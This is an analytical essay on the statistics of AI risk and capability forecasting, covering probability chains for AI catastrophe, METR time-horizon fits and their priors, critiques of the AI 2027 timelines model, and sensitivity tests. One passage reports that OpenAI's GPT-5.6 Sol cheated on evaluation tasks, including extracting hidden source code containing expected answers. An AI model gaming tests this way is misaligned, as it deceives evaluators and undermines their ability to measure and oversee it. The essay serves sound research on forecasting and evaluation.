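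The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for combining forecasts. A forecaster who recommends it as the default cited two large comparisons in which it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean and the median. He recommended the arithmetic mean instead for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Disputes about AI catastrophe often seem to fall under this exception, since people disagree about how the technology works and not just about how to weigh shared evidence.

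### When the steps are correlated

Froolow picked each answer from a random respondent, which treated a person's six answers as unrelated. A commenter showed the effect with an optimist who gives every step 10% and a pessimist who gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a program instead picks each step's answer from either of them at random, the mean is 2.6%, because only one run in 32 takes all six answers from the same person. In the mixed runs, the optimist is right about some steps and the pessimist about others. If they disagree because one believes that advanced AI will be easy to control and the other doesn't, most of these mixtures make little sense.

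Taking the geometric mean of the two totals' odds gives a probability of 0.4%. Froolow thought this was a better summary than the arithmetic mean of 47%, because the arithmetic mean would be almost the same if the optimist's estimate were 1% instead of one in a million. But if each person has an even chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, and a government that planned for 0.4% would be badly prepared.

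Another commenter suggested a direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the random combinations. Froolow did this:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of answers | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean and takes it above the Future Fund's 15%. Missing answers may account for some of the difference. Froolow accepted that his method might be roughly halving the result, but thought this was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. He also pointed out that the correlations between answers were mostly confined to the question about alignment, and that a shorter, four-step chain gave similar results. A critic replied that Froolow should have measured the correlations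 between the logarithms of the probabilities, since the model multiplies the probabilities.

The geometric mean of the odds is a poor way to detect this problem because it hardly changes when the factors are correlated. In the example with six uniform priors, making all six steps share the same probability raises the arithmetic mean from 1.6% to 14%, but raises the geometric mean of the odds only from 0.25% to 0.32%.

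Correlation also matters in newer models of deliberate misuse, such as the risk equation that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Suppose the number of criminal groups is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and the success rate of their attacks is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. Each group makes four attempts a year, and each success costs $2 million. If the two uncertain factors are independent, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If a powerful AI system would both attract more groups and make them more successful, so that 80 groups always have the 8% success rate, the expected harm is $27.2 million. If the additional groups are mostly incompetent, so that 80 groups always have the 2% rate, it is $12.8 million. Each factor has the same distribution in all three cases, so a simulation that draws the factors independently gives an expected harm of $20 million every time.

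### Chains that end in safety

Six uniform priors produce a low risk estimate only because the model assumes that catastrophe requires all six steps. The AI researcher Nate Soares has argued instead that disaster is the default unless several things go right. If survival requires six independent conditions, each with a uniform prior, the mean chance of survival is 1.6% and the mean risk of catastrophe is 98.4%. A modeller who claims to know nothing about any of the steps can therefore get a low or high risk by choosing whether the steps lead to catastrophe or survival.

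The two chains give different results because in one, a single obstacle is enough to prevent the catastrophe, while in the other, a single failure is enough to cause it. Rewording a premise does not change the result if the modeller converts the distribution to match, for example when replacing "the AI escapes control" with "the AI stays under control".

One critic of Froolow's survey expected that repeating it with a chain like Soares's would produce a far higher risk, and thought that result would be just as misleading. Many respondents would give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident, and six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, whatever outcome the chain leads to. Froolow replied that he had found only one published model with probabilities, and that people who believed in a different structure should publish theirs. That is a fair description of the literature in 2022,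 but the lack of a published alternative is not evidence that Carlsmith's structure is right.

The MTAIR team thought it reasonable to be uncertain about the structure itself and proposed comparing models of both kinds. Participants in a workshop on its model also found that some of Carlsmith's steps combine very different situations. For example, to estimate the chance of $1 trillion of damage, an expert has to average over worlds where well-behaved AI systems help with defence, worlds where earlier accidents have led to strict rules, and worlds where a dangerous system appears without warning. Some takeovers, such as a quiet one in which people willingly hand over power, might not involve that much visible damage.

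### A race instead of a chain

Froolow examined one structural assumption himself in a follow-up essay. Carlsmith's chain gives the probability that AI eventually causes a catastrophe, but it omits the possibility that something else happens first, such as researchers solving the alignment problem, or a pandemic or nuclear war destroying civilisation. Froolow therefore adapted the chain to model which outcome comes first. He fixed each step's probability at its average and drew the time each stage takes from his survey.

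The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The starting figure is close to the 9.7% that the arithmetic means gave in his first essay. Part of the reduction comes from worlds where another catastrophe happens first, so that part is not good news.

Here, unlike in a simple product, uncertainty changes the mean. The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only these medians, the solution always arrives too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution before the catastrophe, and a model that draws dates from the whole range includes such cases. As a simplified example, suppose the catastrophe is expected in 2055 and the solution in 2060, with independent, normally distributed errors that each have a standard deviation of ten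 years. The solution then comes first 36% of the time.

The race also makes the result depend on when AGI arrives. Moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Froolow's model because researchers had more time to solve alignment. He was not confident that the model could support precise conclusions about delay. The model assumes that progress on alignment depends on time rather than money or expertise. It also assumes that researchers solve the problem all at once, after which the risk of losing control of AI is zero. In an exploratory version, he also counted a reliable test for misaligned systems as a solution if it came before people had given those systems much power. This moved much of the remaining risk to the outcome where alignment succeeds.

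## Capability estimates at the end of the test range

In Froolow's race between catastrophe and alignment, the risk depended heavily on when AGI arrives. Many forecasts of that date use measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time skilled people need to complete it.

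METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, but never more than 30. Earlier AI systems failed most of the long tasks, so their time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeeded half the time, lay well inside this range. By early 2026 the leading systems were solving some of the hardest tasks, and their estimated horizons depended more on the statistical model.

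### A curve with two parameters

METR assumes that the probability p of completing a task of length t follows a logistic curve:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)ᵝ]

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is 1/2 when t equals h. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon depends on both and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours and β is 1, the system completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If β is 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

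For each system, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### A prior centred on zero

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also penalised steep slopes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, explains the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). For each system, the program maximised

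C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the log-likelihood minus β²/10. In Bayesian terms, a normal prior centred on 0 with variance v subtracts β²/(2v) from the log-likelihood, so the penalty was equivalent to a normal prior on the slope with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5. The most probable slope under this prior is zero, which would mean that a system does equally well on tasks of one minute and one day.

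The penalty made every curve flatter. Suppose a strong system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and the suite has many tasks of about that length but few longer ones. The fitted curve must pass close to 80% at one hour, whatever its slope. The horizon, the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, is four hours with a slope of 1 and 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8. For a weak system that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the horizon is shorter than the tasks in the data, and reducing the slope from 1 to 0.8 lowers it from 15 minutes to 10.6.

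Barry found this pattern in the real estimates. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, with less effect in between. It generally lowered the 80% horizons. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. METR removed it by raising C to 100,000, which makes the equivalent prior too wide to have any practical effect.

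One can tell little about a prior's influence from its variance without also knowing how the model weights the data. With a variance of 5, this prior makes a slope of 0.5 only 1% more probable than a slope of 0.6, which is about the slope of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. Hundreds of test results should easily outweigh such a slight preference, so the program probably gave them much less than full weight. Barry states the formula only up to a constant factor, so the weights may have added up to one, which would mean that the program treated the whole suite as a single observation. If the program had instead given full weight to 100 observations, a prior would have needed a variance of 0.05 to have the same influence. Such a prior makes a slope of 0.5 three times as probable as one of 0.6.

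A prior on the slope was a sound idea, but it should not have been centred on zero. Barry instead pulled each system's slope towards the average of all systems. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as he made the pull stronger, until every system had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed this with METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of the paper's 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Each system has so few informative tasks that using data from the others apparently adds more information than it loses.

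### Twelve hours, or seven

Barry then tested other assumptions, mainly on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was therefore closest to the end of the suite. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This seems absurd, because the altered record is strictly better than the real one.

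Failures on tasks of a few minutes can add hours to the estimated 50% time horizon because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. AI systems occasionally fail such tasks anyway. A failure to which the curve assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task with even odds. Fitting therefore produces a flatter curve, which avoids a few very large losses but reaches 50% later. When Barry removed the failures on short tasks, the curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

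He also replaced the logistic curve with others, including curves that always leave some chance of failing an easy task and methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's model.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
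|---|---|
| METR's model after the fix | 12 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 h |
| Same slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The correction is for errors in the human times, which METR's model treats as exact. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts by skilled people are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody has completed a task, METR uses an estimate of the time needed, and 80% of these estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than recorded, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its recorded time is too high. This inflates the horizons of the best systems. To estimate the effect, Barry added further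 noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. He considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

As a simpler check, Barry lowered every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10% to 15%, and some were still longer than eight hours. He takes this as a sign that the long horizons are not due to a few tasks whose lengths were grossly overestimated. That inference is reasonable, but with no task longer than eight hours, any horizon above eight hours depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

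The fall to about seven hours on private tasks has a different cause. Roughly 15% of the suite is public, and a developer could have trained on it. Most systems had similar horizons when these tasks were removed, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from a few research engineering tasks. On one, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and its predecessor never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at tasks of this type, and that the result mainly reflects how few long tasks there are.

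Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's own 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. All the estimates in the table fall within that interval. It extends much further upwards than downwards because the tasks that Opus 4.6 solves establish a lower bound on its ability, but there are too few tasks beyond its ability to establish an upper bound. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the analysis.

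### Beyond the longest tasks

METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements at this length unstable. It is reasonable to report the result as "at least 16 hours", as long as forecasters do not enter 16 hours in their models as the system's actual horizon or as a maximum.

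In its predeployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) found that the system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated such attempts, and METR did not consider any of the values reliable. The highest is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so estimates between 30 and 270 hours depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. Reclassifying a few results can also move the curve a long way when there are almost no tasks on one side of the 50% point, though it has little effect when there are many on both sides.

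Extending the curve also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this within the range of the existing tasks by estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, where there are many tasks, but rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling elsewhere. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Another flat stretch could exist at 50 or 500 hours, where there are no tasks.

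METR has since tried other measurements. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. In one of the new tasks, AI systems designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful.

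Adding longer tasks extends the test range, which should provide some of the information that Barry's estimates lacked. But timing people on very long tasks is expensive. METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks in the earlier suite and used expert estimates instead. These estimates were most common among the longest tasks, so a suite with much longer tasks may depend on them even more.

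### Doubling times and growth curves

For forecasting, the growth rate matters more than the horizon of any one system. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed the treatment of human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction for noise lowers them.

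However, an error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and recent horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they did. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

The date at which a system reaches a given time horizon can depend more on the assumed growth rate than on the starting estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the 1.1 suite, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which gives doubling times of 3.6 and 7.6 months. Starting from 12 hours, a system would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, after 14 months at the faster rate and 29 months at the slower one. Starting from Barry's figure of seven hours for private tasks adds about three months to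 the first date and six to the second. The essay forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A constant rate fits the same recent data, so this forecast depends on an argument about what caused the recent speed-up.

A Bayesian re-analysis posted online examined the shape of growth directly. It used an item response model, which statisticians developed for school exams. The model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The analyst then fitted four curves for the growth of ability over time:

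- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon
- a quadratic curve, which rises faster than that
- a power law, which could have been faster or slower but came out faster
- a curve that levels off.

All four curves fitted the results about equally well, and their Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, were the same to three decimal places. But their forecasts were very different. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three all reached it eventually. Since the data hardly favour any curve over another, the overall forecast is mostly an average of the curves' forecasts, weighted by the forecaster's prior.

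An equally weighted average of only the two faster curves gave a date of about April 2031 for reaching a horizon of 125 years at 80% success. The straight line gave a date roughly 1.7 years later. A member of METR's team replied that including older systems, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, should help to separate the curves. When the analyst added them, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although all of them fitted a visible bend in the trend poorly. The older data did not separate the curves because they differ mainly in what they predict for the future.

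The estimate also depends on how the 80% success horizon is defined. In this model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long. The horizon can therefore be the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty for their length, or on randomly chosen tasks, where the very hard ones lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first horizon was about 21 minutes and the second was less than one minute. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. The choice of definition matters a great deal to somebody deciding which tasks to delegate, but it moved the date in the example above by less than a year.

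### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast to use time horizons is *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. One of its supporting models estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and calculates how long the horizon will take to reach a threshold. Two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, set this threshold at 1.5 months and 10 years respectively. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to faster growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

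If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before and the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, and it passes every finite threshold before then. A computational physicist who published a long critique of the model pointed out that the starting horizon then hardly matters. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of 10 working years, without the model's other adjustments.

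| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Lowering the starting value by a factor of 60 billion delays the result on the faster curve by only eight months. In a run of the actual simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, the most probable date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

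The faster curve in effect sets a latest possible date by assumption. The original simulation varied the first doubling time, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months, which puts that date between 25 and 90 months after the start. It kept the reduction fixed at 10%, but a 5% reduction would have moved the latest possible date in the central case from 45 months to 90. The average date also depends on the probability given to each curve. If the two curves in the table are the only options, raising the probability of faster growth from 20% to 80% brings the average date forward from 66 months to 44, without any change in the evidence.

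The forecasters gave several reasons to expect faster growth. They argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than the step from one day to two, that the doubling time had recently shortened, and that an AI system as capable as any human might have no limit on the length of task it can do. The critic replied that none of this supports the assumption that each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. He fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points that were almost indistinguishable over the past. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also noted that the model added a further speed-up from AI-assisted research to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

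Lifland checked the critique before publication and accepted parts of it, but disagreed about method. He agreed to remove an argument based on the shrinking delay between developing and releasing a system. The critic had shown that this argument, if it supported any conclusion, supported slower growth. Lifland also agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's simulations. His June 2025 revision treated the rate at which doublings get shorter as uncertain.

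The team also answered that it preferred a second model, which begins with the date when AI systems reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters took 1.5 to be the level of the best human experts. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, assuming that it would level off at 2.0, and reported that limits between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of these limits are above 1.5, and with a limit of 1.4 the curve would never reach the target. When the critic let the data determine the limit, the fitted value was only slightly above the scores that AI systems had already achieved. He did not believe that result either, because the limit of a logistic curve is hard to estimate until growth has clearly begun to slow. The simulation used a distribution for the date from each forecaster instead of the fitted date, though Lifland described these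 distributions as informed by the fit.

Making the growth assumption explicit did not make the forecast less dependent on it. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, accepts the argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but says there is little data on how much faster. He writes that in a later version of the AI Futures model, changing only the parameter for this speedup can move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The uncertainty in current time horizons is minor by comparison, even though Kwa could not tell whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

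In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said that he now expected an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI systems speed up their own development, in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic as the most influential new evidence behind such warnings. The report gave a very rough estimate that AI development there was moving about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI systems. This estimate is direct evidence about the feedback that the forecasters had to assume in 2025, so it is more useful for choosing between growth curves than another time-horizon estimate would be. However, Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot judge how far the estimate should change their priors.

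### Success rates on real research tasks

Evidence from outside the test suite suggests much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that both *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research.

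METR's logistic curve can be used to convert these rates into rough horizons. If every task is assigned the logarithmic midpoint of its length band, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The October horizon is far below METR's corrected estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the doubling time is not very different from the four months in METR's data. By the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose from 13 minutes to only 16, which is consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

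The 50% horizon in October lies within the shorter band, so the data constrain it fairly well. The 80% horizons lie far below both bands and depend on the slope, which fell from 1.0 to about 0.66 between the two dates. Each date has only two success rates, so the curve fits them perfectly and the fit can't test whether its shape is right. Determining whether reliability has really improved so little would require success rates for tasks of 10 to 20 minutes.

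## How to tell whether a prior or bound drives the result

In a sensitivity analysis, you change a model's inputs or assumptions to see how far the result moves. When Barry did this by refitting METR's data under other assumptions, the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 moved by hours, although the test results were mostly the same. Two of the tests below, power-scaling and simulated data, only work on models with a likelihood. The others also work on a simulation that only propagates experts' estimates.

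### Widen the bound and refit

The first test is to plot the posterior and check whether the curve falls close to zero at each assumed bound. If it doesn't, the modeller moves that bound outwards and refits the model until the result stops changing. For the filter that failed in 12 of 100 trials, a uniform prior from 0 to 10% gives a posterior mean of 8.5%. The mean rises to 12.5% with the upper bound at 20% and to 12.7% with it at 30%, and stays there even if the modeller removes the bound.

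A posterior that piles up against a bound is a warning sign that the bound is driving the result. Tak, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Six Maxims of Statistical Acumen for Astronomical Data Analysis*, using a quasar that appears twice in the sky because a galaxy in front of it bends its light. Astronomers want to know how much later changes in brightness reach us in one image than in the other. With a uniform prior from −1,179 to 1,179 days, the posterior for this delay peaks at about 425 days. When the team raised the lower bound to 430 days, excluding that peak, the posterior piled up against the new bound. They advise researchers who see such a pile-up to check whether their conclusions survive a change of bounds.

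They do not consider a pile-up at a natural bound a problem, such as when a mass or age estimate is close to zero. Nobody needs to widen such a bound, but the shape of the prior near it can still matter, as it does for a filter that never fails.

Sometimes the estimate keeps rising as the modeller raises the prior's upper bound. Suppose an AI system solves every task in a suite whose longest task takes 20 hours, and all time horizons above 20 hours fit this record equally well. With a uniform prior up to 40 hours, the estimate is about 30 hours. Raising the bound to 80 hours gives 50, and raising it to 160 gives 90. The posterior is flat and does not pile up near the bound, but the data provide no upper limit, so the modeller should report only the lower limit.

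A peak near a bound can also come from a fault elsewhere in the model. An earlier analysis of the same quasar left out the extra flickering caused by stars in the foreground galaxy. Its posterior peaked near 1,100 days, close to the upper bound, with only a tiny bump near 400. The peak near 1,100 days disappeared when the model included the flickering.

A simulation without data has no posterior that could pile up against a bound, so the modeller has to change the bounds and rerun the model to see how much they matter. For example, the mean of a PERT distribution is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum)/6. If an expert gives 20, 50 and 200 for the number of criminal groups, the mean is 70. Doubling the maximum to 400 raises the mean to 103, and expected harm rises by almost half.

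### Keep the expert's interval and change the distribution

Different distributions can fit the same expert's range, so the second test tries several. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that between 10 and 200 groups will attempt an attack, a 5% chance of fewer, and a 5% chance of more. Each group makes four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The table compares a uniform distribution, a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, and a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the number of groups is normally distributed and the number itself has a long, unbounded upper tail.

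| Distribution | Median number of groups | Mean | Expected harm a year | Chance of more than 300 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 105 | 105 | $42 million | 0 |
| Uniform on a log scale | 45 | 68 | $27 million | 0 |
| Lognormal | 45 | 68 | $27 million | 1.8% |

If the expert adds that the median is about 45, the uniform distribution no longer fits. The other two still fit and give the same expected harm, but they give different results for very bad years. Whether the choice between them matters therefore depends on which figure the reader needs, so a modeller should run this test on the figure that will inform the decision.

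When data are available, swapping priors can also show which one predicts better. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, modelled crime rates in 47 American states with 15 explanatory factors. They tried two priors for the share of the variation that these factors explain, Beta(3,7) and Beta(0.45,1.05). Both have a mean of 30%, but the first has the weight of ten trials and the second has the weight of one and a half. The posterior median was 42% with the first prior and 72% with the second. The second prior also gave better predictions for states left out of the fit.

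Swapping distributions doesn't change the expert's range, and experts' ranges tend to be too narrow. If the range from 10 to 200 has only a 70% chance of containing the true number, instead of 90%, the mean of the lognormal distribution rises from 68 groups to 127. That change is bigger than any in the table, so the test should include a wider range as well as other distributions.

### Strengthen and weaken the prior

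Kallioinen and colleagues propose a test that needs no alternative prior. It raises the prior's density to a power, multiplies it by the likelihood as usual and compares the new posterior with the old one. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. Doing the same to the likelihood has roughly the effect of adding or removing data. For a normal prior, a power of 2 divides the standard deviation by √2. A Beta(a, b) prior raised to the power α becomes

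Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1)

so squaring Beta(1,9) gives Beta(1,17). The table applies this to four versions of the filter example.

| Prior and data | Estimate | With the prior squared | With the likelihood squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,9), 2 failures in 10 trials | 15.0% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| Beta(1,9), 200 failures in 1,000 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| Beta(1,999), no failures in 100 | 0.091% | 0.048% | 0.083% |
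| Uniform from 0 to 10%, 30 failures in 100 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

With ten trials, strengthening the prior lowers the estimate and strengthening the likelihood raises it, which is a sign that the prior and the data conflict. With 1,000 trials, the prior hardly affects the estimate. The third row follows an example in the paper, in which a researcher expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000 and then sees 100 cases without the event. Doubling the weight of the prior nearly halves the estimate, while doubling the data lowers it by only 8%, because 100 cases provide little information about a rate that low.

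In the last row, the bound excludes the observed failure rate of 30%, but power-scaling doesn't detect the error. It has no effect on a uniform prior or its bounds, because the density inside the bounds stays constant when raised to a power and the density outside them stays zero. Detecting this error requires widening the bound.

The method uses powers close to 1 and doesn't refit the model. It weights each existing random draw from the posterior by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. It then measures the distance between the old and new distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing whole distributions matters because extra data may narrow a posterior without moving its mean. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a distance of 0.05 or more per doubling of the power as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal distribution, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 0.3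 standard deviations.

The test can reveal priors that are stronger than the modeller intended. In a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, the team gave every coefficient the same prior, and the posterior looked reasonable. But the test flagged the coefficient for wrist circumference, with a prior sensitivity of 0.12. Wrists vary much less in size than abdomens, so each centimetre of wrist can plausibly have a larger effect, and the shared prior pulled the wrist coefficient towards zero. When the team scaled the priors to each measurement, its estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

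But small changes in power can fail to reveal large effects. In a model of a treatment for ear infections, an unreasonable prior on one parameter triggered a warning for that parameter but not for the treatment effects. Yet the treatment effects also changed when the team refitted the model with better priors. The team also cautions against adjusting a prior until the warnings stop. A prior based on real knowledge may reasonably conflict with a small data set.

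This test would suit the hierarchical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to their laboratory trial, because the paper does not report the model's priors but the code is public. In a hierarchical model, the analyst should scale only the top-level priors, because scaling the lower levels too would count the change twice.

### Simulate data with a known answer

The fourth test measures coverage directly. The modeller picks a true value, generates artificial data of the same size as the real data, runs the whole analysis and records whether the interval contains the true value. The modeller repeats this thousands of times, then starts again with another true value. Some of the true values should lie close to the assumed bound and some beyond it.

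For the filter, we can calculate the result of such a simulation exactly. The table shows how often a 95% credible interval from 100 trials contains the true failure rate. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability on each side.

| True failure rate | Coverage, uniform prior from 0 to 10% | Coverage, uniform prior from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 97% |
| 9% | 95% | 95% |
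| 9.9% | 54% | 94% |
| 12% | 0% | 96% |

Coverage collapses only in the last percentage point before the bound, so a modeller who tried only 5% and 9% would conclude that the bound is harmless.

Researchers can also test a diagnostic on data simulated from a known model. Kallioinen and colleagues generated 1,000 small data sets this way and analysed them with the same model. Their measure of prior sensitivity was high when the explanatory factors separated successes from failures perfectly or almost perfectly, and low otherwise. A warning can therefore appear even when the model is correct, if the data contain too little information. This matters for AI evaluations, where a system may solve every easy task and fail every hard one.

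Simulated data follow whatever assumptions the modeller builds into them. A simulation that treats 100 trials as independent will show good coverage even if the real trials are ten prompts, each worded ten ways. The modeller should therefore also simulate data that break the analysis's assumptions, for example with correlated trials.

When there are no data to test a model against, the closest substitute is to ask the experts questions with known answers and count how often their ranges contain the true answer. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested experts' ranges this way.

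### Rank the inputs by influence

A model may have dozens of inputs, and few teams have time to examine them all. Borgonovo's delta measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. The modeller fixes one input at a value from its distribution, reruns the simulation and compares the new distribution of results with the original. Half the area between the two density curves is the share of the probability that has moved. Delta is the average of this share over the possible values of the input. It is 0 if the result is independent of the input and close to 1 if the input almost completely determines the result.

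Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated delta for the four factors of the risk equation in SaferAI's models of nine kinds of cyberattack, at three levels of AI capability. All four factors contributed similar amounts to the spread in total risk. If that is right, better data on one factor alone would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

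However, delta takes the ranges in the model as given. Suppose four independent factors are lognormal, each with a 90% range whose upper end is ten times its lower end. Each then contributes a quarter of the variance of the logarithm of harm. If an overconfident expert gives one factor a range whose upper end is only twice its lower end, that factor's share drops to 3%. A team that followed this ranking would study the other three factors and leave the overconfident estimate unexamined.

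SaferAI's models could well have this problem. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models acting as experts estimated it for the rest. Murray and colleagues report that the language models often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline ranges they were shown. In the scenario both groups estimated, the human experts' results had longer tails at higher levels of AI capability, but the language models' results showed no clear pattern.

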